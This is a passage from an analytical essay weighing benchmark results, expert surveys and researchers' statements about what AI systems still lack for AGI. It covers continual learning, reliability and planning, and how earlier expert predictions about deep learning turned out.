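This doesn't refute Patel's reasoning, because he predicted rapid progress once AI could write good copies of common programs itself. OSWorld also runs on virtual machines that testers can reset, so it covers a form of computer use that models can practice repeatedly. Live websites change, require passwords and block automated visitors. Models still make errors in visual perception on other tests, and such errors would matter here too, since misreading one button can spoil a long task.

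### Changes that happen together

Better models are only part of the reason scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. For its later tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and the critical second agent. It also let Fable 5 spend $150 per project, against $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 charges more per token. Each of these changes could raise the score even if the model stayed the same.

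Spending at OpenAI rose just as quickly, with the median researcher using $1,500 worth of agent work a day in September and $2,400 in October. OpenAI warned that its staff may give agents different tasks as the models improve, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The success rate would understate progress if staff hand over harder work, and overstate it if they learn which tasks suit agents and stick to those.

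Demand also affects which weaknesses last. Companies pay much more for AI that writes software than for AI that transcribes music, so poor transcription may only mean that few developers have worked on it. Attention matters in mathematics too. *Quanta Magazine* reports that a website listing Paul Erdős's problems marked 111 of them as solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, including some that mathematicians had solved years earlier without anyone noticing.

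METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same training program run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had the same task and time, and random assignment made the groups' skill equal on average, so the model made the difference. But Fable 5 is better than Opus 4.6 in many ways, and the experiment can't show which of those improvements saved the time.

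## What experts have judged, and how their judgements have fared

When experiments can't separate the causes of progress, we can still ask the people who build and study AI systems what is missing. They have seen far more failures than appear in any test's results. But their answers have changed quickly, and several confident ones turned out to be wrong within a few years.

### Surveys and interviews

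*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed researchers in 2012 and 2013, just as deep learning was taking off. The survey went to people who had attended AI conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI authors. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied. In one question, respondents chose which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. They could pick any number of the 17 options. The table shows some of the results.

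| Approach | Share who chose it (%) |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9 |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine modules for different abilities) | 42.0 |
| Algorithms found in the brain | 42.0 |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6 |
| Faster hardware | 37.3 |
| Large datasets | 35.5 |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5 |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3 |

Neural networks, large datasets and fast hardware, which today's language models rely on, each got fewer votes than cognitive science. Respondents weren't simply voting for their own field, since the PT-AI conference website counts 107 computer scientists among them and only 14 people from psychology or cognitive science. Cognitive science led neural networks by only about 14 votes.

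Müller and Bostrom attached little importance to the list of options. They put the question first mainly to make respondents think about what human-level AI would take before giving a date, and found no relevant link between the approaches respondents chose and their dates. The question also asked about research methods, so the answers can't show which ability respondents thought was missing.

In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 researchers about what kept deep learning from producing a system that does as well as an average adult on the cognitive tests relevant to paid work. Fifteen worked in machine learning or computer science, and the rest in philosophy, psychology, neuroscience, mathematics and engineering. Together they named 40 limitations, ranging from grammar to conscious perception.

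Cremer then looked for the issues that optimists and pessimists both brought up to support opposite conclusions. There were five:

- whether neural networks form abstract concepts;
- whether their ability to generalise justifies optimism;
- whether they need causal models that explain their surroundings, and can build them;
- whether planning will emerge if the training environment is complex enough;
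- whether a system has to learn by acting in a real environment.

Pessimists thought that important insights were still missing. Optimists thought either that more data and computing power would supply the missing skill or that intelligence didn't require it. Evidence that networks lack the skill can't refute the second view.

The best-known recent survey is in *Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025), from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of the 475 researchers surveyed, 76% of those who answered a question about scaling up current approaches thought that doing so was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

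The survey question covered all current approaches to AI, although people often quote this figure as a judgement about language models. The 76% may also represent only about 110 people, because respondents to AAAI (2025) chose which topics to answer. That estimate assumes that 31% answered the questions on AGI, the same share as answered those on embodied AI, which studies robots and other agents with bodies. Two thirds of the whole sample worked in universities.

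The survey question didn't cover what else would be needed, but the panel's own report lists long-term planning, continual learning, episodic memory and causal reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when the first reasoning models were just appearing.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI could take over AI research. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data, neither of which is an ability like memory or reasoning. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling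 good ideas from bad ones, because a model can easily produce many. In Epoch AI's later tests, models were poor judges of their own research, which supports those two researchers' view.

### What leading researchers name now

In an April 2026 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, Demis Hassabis named continual learning, memory and reasoning as bottlenecks. On reasoning, he complained that models able to solve hard mathematics problems still make basic logical mistakes. His forecasts for AGI have moved earlier, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he thought it could be five to ten years away, in May 2026 he suggested around 2030, and in October he said 2028 or 2029.

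The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* adds world models, roughly internal models of how things in the world behave, to his list. It notes that Hassabis sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" and "continual learning" for the same thing, which would reduce his three gaps to two. It also questions how he can expect solutions within a few years when he doesn't seem sure that his list is complete. One possible answer is that other gaps closed about that fast, but this relies on the general pace of research, since nobody has shown how to close these particular gaps.

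Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has changed his emphasis. In 2023 Patel asked him what the reason would be if language models turned out to have little economic value. Sutskever thought this unlikely but said the reason would be poor reliability, because people would still have to check everything. In late 2025 he agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major gap, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Dario Amodei is less worried, and said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems".

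Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the field has mistaken one part of intelligence for the whole. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls the fluent use of language a huge and unexpected breakthrough, but puts it at "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", a figure he didn't derive from any measurement. His main objection is that a model's weights never change while people use it. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of one of his talks, also calls for world models, planning, high-level knowledge that a system can learn, and learning how to generalise.

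A share like a quarter makes sense if intelligence is a plain average of its parts, and in a plain average no part is a bottleneck. Sutton's actual argument is stronger. He thinks the world is so much more complex than any mind that every system has to work with rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. If he is right, a system that stopped learning would fall behind however good its language was. But his argument, like Patel's, doesn't establish that the adjustments have to be in the weights.

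Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposes a two-part cure. First, the system learns a separate step size for each weight. Most steps would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights. Second, the system keeps adding new units with random weights and retains the useful ones, because ordinary training uses up the variety that a network starts with. His group published an algorithm for the second part in *Nature*. Khurram Javed, his co-founder at a new company, Oak Lab, doubts that anyone could add these methods to an existing language model and thinks developers would have to train a new one from the start.

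Javed also says one kind of continual learning is already in use. As he understands it, the company Cursor collects data from many users of its code-completion tool and updates the model's weights in large batches. Large batches reduce forgetting, but this approach wouldn't help an accountant who wants to teach an assistant one firm's format.

Sutton also claims that the field has no example of a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, seems to be a counterexample, because it learned to predict what mattered in a game and used those predictions to search ahead. Javed narrows the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions.

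Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a similar list in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He named understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning, and said language models had these abilities only in a very primitive form, if at all.

The longest of the recent lists is Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, which names six problems:

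- hierarchical planning, where a task such as making a sandwich contains smaller tasks, which contain smaller ones again;
- continual learning;
- learning from video;
- learning from little data;
- generalising to unfamiliar situations;
- reliability.

Bouchard argues that predicting video pixel by pixel produces an unmanageable number of possibilities because a pixel, unlike a word, doesn't carry meaning by itself. On learning from little data, Bouchard cites DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. It studied 971,000 games between people, about 18 years of continuous play, and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years.

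Continual learning is on nearly all these lists, and LeCun's lasting memory is close to it. None of them includes language.

### How earlier claims turned out

In 2017 François Chollet wrote *The limitations of deep learning* for the blog of Keras, his software library. He argued that deep learning could never learn to turn a product manager's description of a program into code, even from millions of examples, because programming requires reasoning. Coding agents now do this, and at OpenAI they finish some tasks that would take a person several hours. Chollet could reply that these agents also learned from rewards and can run their code to test it, whereas he meant a network trained only on pairs of descriptions and programs. He may be right about networks trained that way, but the essay would have misled anyone who relied on it to judge whether neural networks would learn to program.

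In January 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstract idea from a verbal definition. He made up the word "schmister" for a sister over 10 but under 21. After hearing the definition once, a person can say whether they have a schmister. Two years later, GPT-3 could use made-up words sensibly in new sentences when OpenAI gave it their definitions. But the definitions were only in its context window, so it kept nothing for the next conversation. Marcus's claim was wrong about using a new concept but still holds for lasting learning.

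Marcus had also written that deep learning techniques "have no obvious ways of performing logical inferences", and he stands by this in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*. Models have since learned to write long chains of inference, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus was closer to the truth in proposing to combine neural networks with other tools, since that proof relied on the proof-checking language Lean. But in 2022 PaLM made large gains by writing out its steps, without any such tool.

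One of the 40 limitations Cremer listed was that networks were poor at building and parsing sentences according to grammatical rules. This claim failed quickly, because GPT-3 came out within months of the last interviews and wrote mostly grammatical sentences.

Sutskever's worry about reliability has held up much better. The best models still lose marks on the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam* when they must answer correctly every time. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that agents complete 50% of the time has grown much faster than the length they complete 80% of the time.

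Bouchard claimed in November 2025 that language models had made no progress on any of the six problems. A commenter objected that OpenAI's o3 had reached human level on the first version of ARC-AGI, which should count as some progress on generalising and learning from little data. The best models have since come close to the maximum score on the third version too, so "no progress" is hard to defend. Continual learning and reliability still look like problems.

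Optimists have a poor record too. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1972 Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists about when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 17% answered 20 years (1992) and 19% answered 50 years (2022).

Marcus quotes a more specific forecast, made in 2016 by Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher. Ng thought AI could probably automate, then or in the near future, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Ten years later, models still misread pictures that people understand at a glance.

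Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, the prediction looks wrong. No leading developer appears to have released a general model that keeps updating its weights as it learns from each user, and the best system on Continual Learning Bench missed most of the possible gain from experience. Douglas might still argue that long context windows and notes count as a satisfying solution.

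Sometimes a whole panel was too cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the likelihood at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. About a year later, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, though it worked with a mathematician. A single outcome can't show which group judged better, since events with a 30% chance do happen, but even the confident quarter was forecasting over a fifteen-year period.

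### Why such judgements are weak evidence

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median expert gave even odds of a machine that could do most professions by 2040. Later surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for even odds was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. The 2023 survey also asked the similar-sounding question of when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the median date was 2116. Cremer noticed that researchers also seemed to mean different things by "abstraction" and "generalisation". So we may not be able to tell whether two experts agree from the abilities they say are missing.

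Money and reputation also affect what people say. Sutton and LeCun have founded companies that pursue alternatives to today's language models, so they benefit if those models look limited. Amodei's company sells language models, so he benefits if the gaps look small. Hassabis has acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI seriously. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed said universities are biased towards scepticism. One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and a doctoral student said academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk ridicule.

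Statements against a speaker's interest deserve somewhat more weight. Hassabis runs the lab that makes Gemini, so his admission that it lacks continual learning is more informative than the same remark from a competitor. Sutton's praise for language models deserves somewhat more weight for the same reason.

The biggest problem is probably how experts draw up these lists. They look at what current models do badly and name the abilities that would have prevented the failures. Developers work on the same failures, and whatever they fix disappears from the next list, so the remaining items always look essential. In 2018 a careful observer could have made a good case for including grammar or learning from definitions, and neither is on anyone's list now.

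An ability that stays on experts' lists through several generations of models is a better candidate for a bottleneck. Continual learning is one example, since Hassabis and colleagues were already discussing it in 2017. But its persistence shows only that the problem is hard. To show that it is a bottleneck, experts would have to say how far a system could get if everything else improved and continual learning didn't, and they rarely do.

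The forum post on Hassabis suggests that a better survey would ask people to forecast continual learning, world models, reasoning, planning and the generation of new ideas separately. Cremer proposed that pessimists should set tasks that would change their minds if solved, and that optimists should try to solve them.

When Field and colleagues asked their interviewees what they would count as a milestone, one professor described a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used software library. About a year later, Claude's shortened proof of the Riemann hypothesis was more than seven times that length, and a computer had checked every line. Rewriting PyTorch would be harder to verify, because someone would also have to check that the new code does everything its users need.
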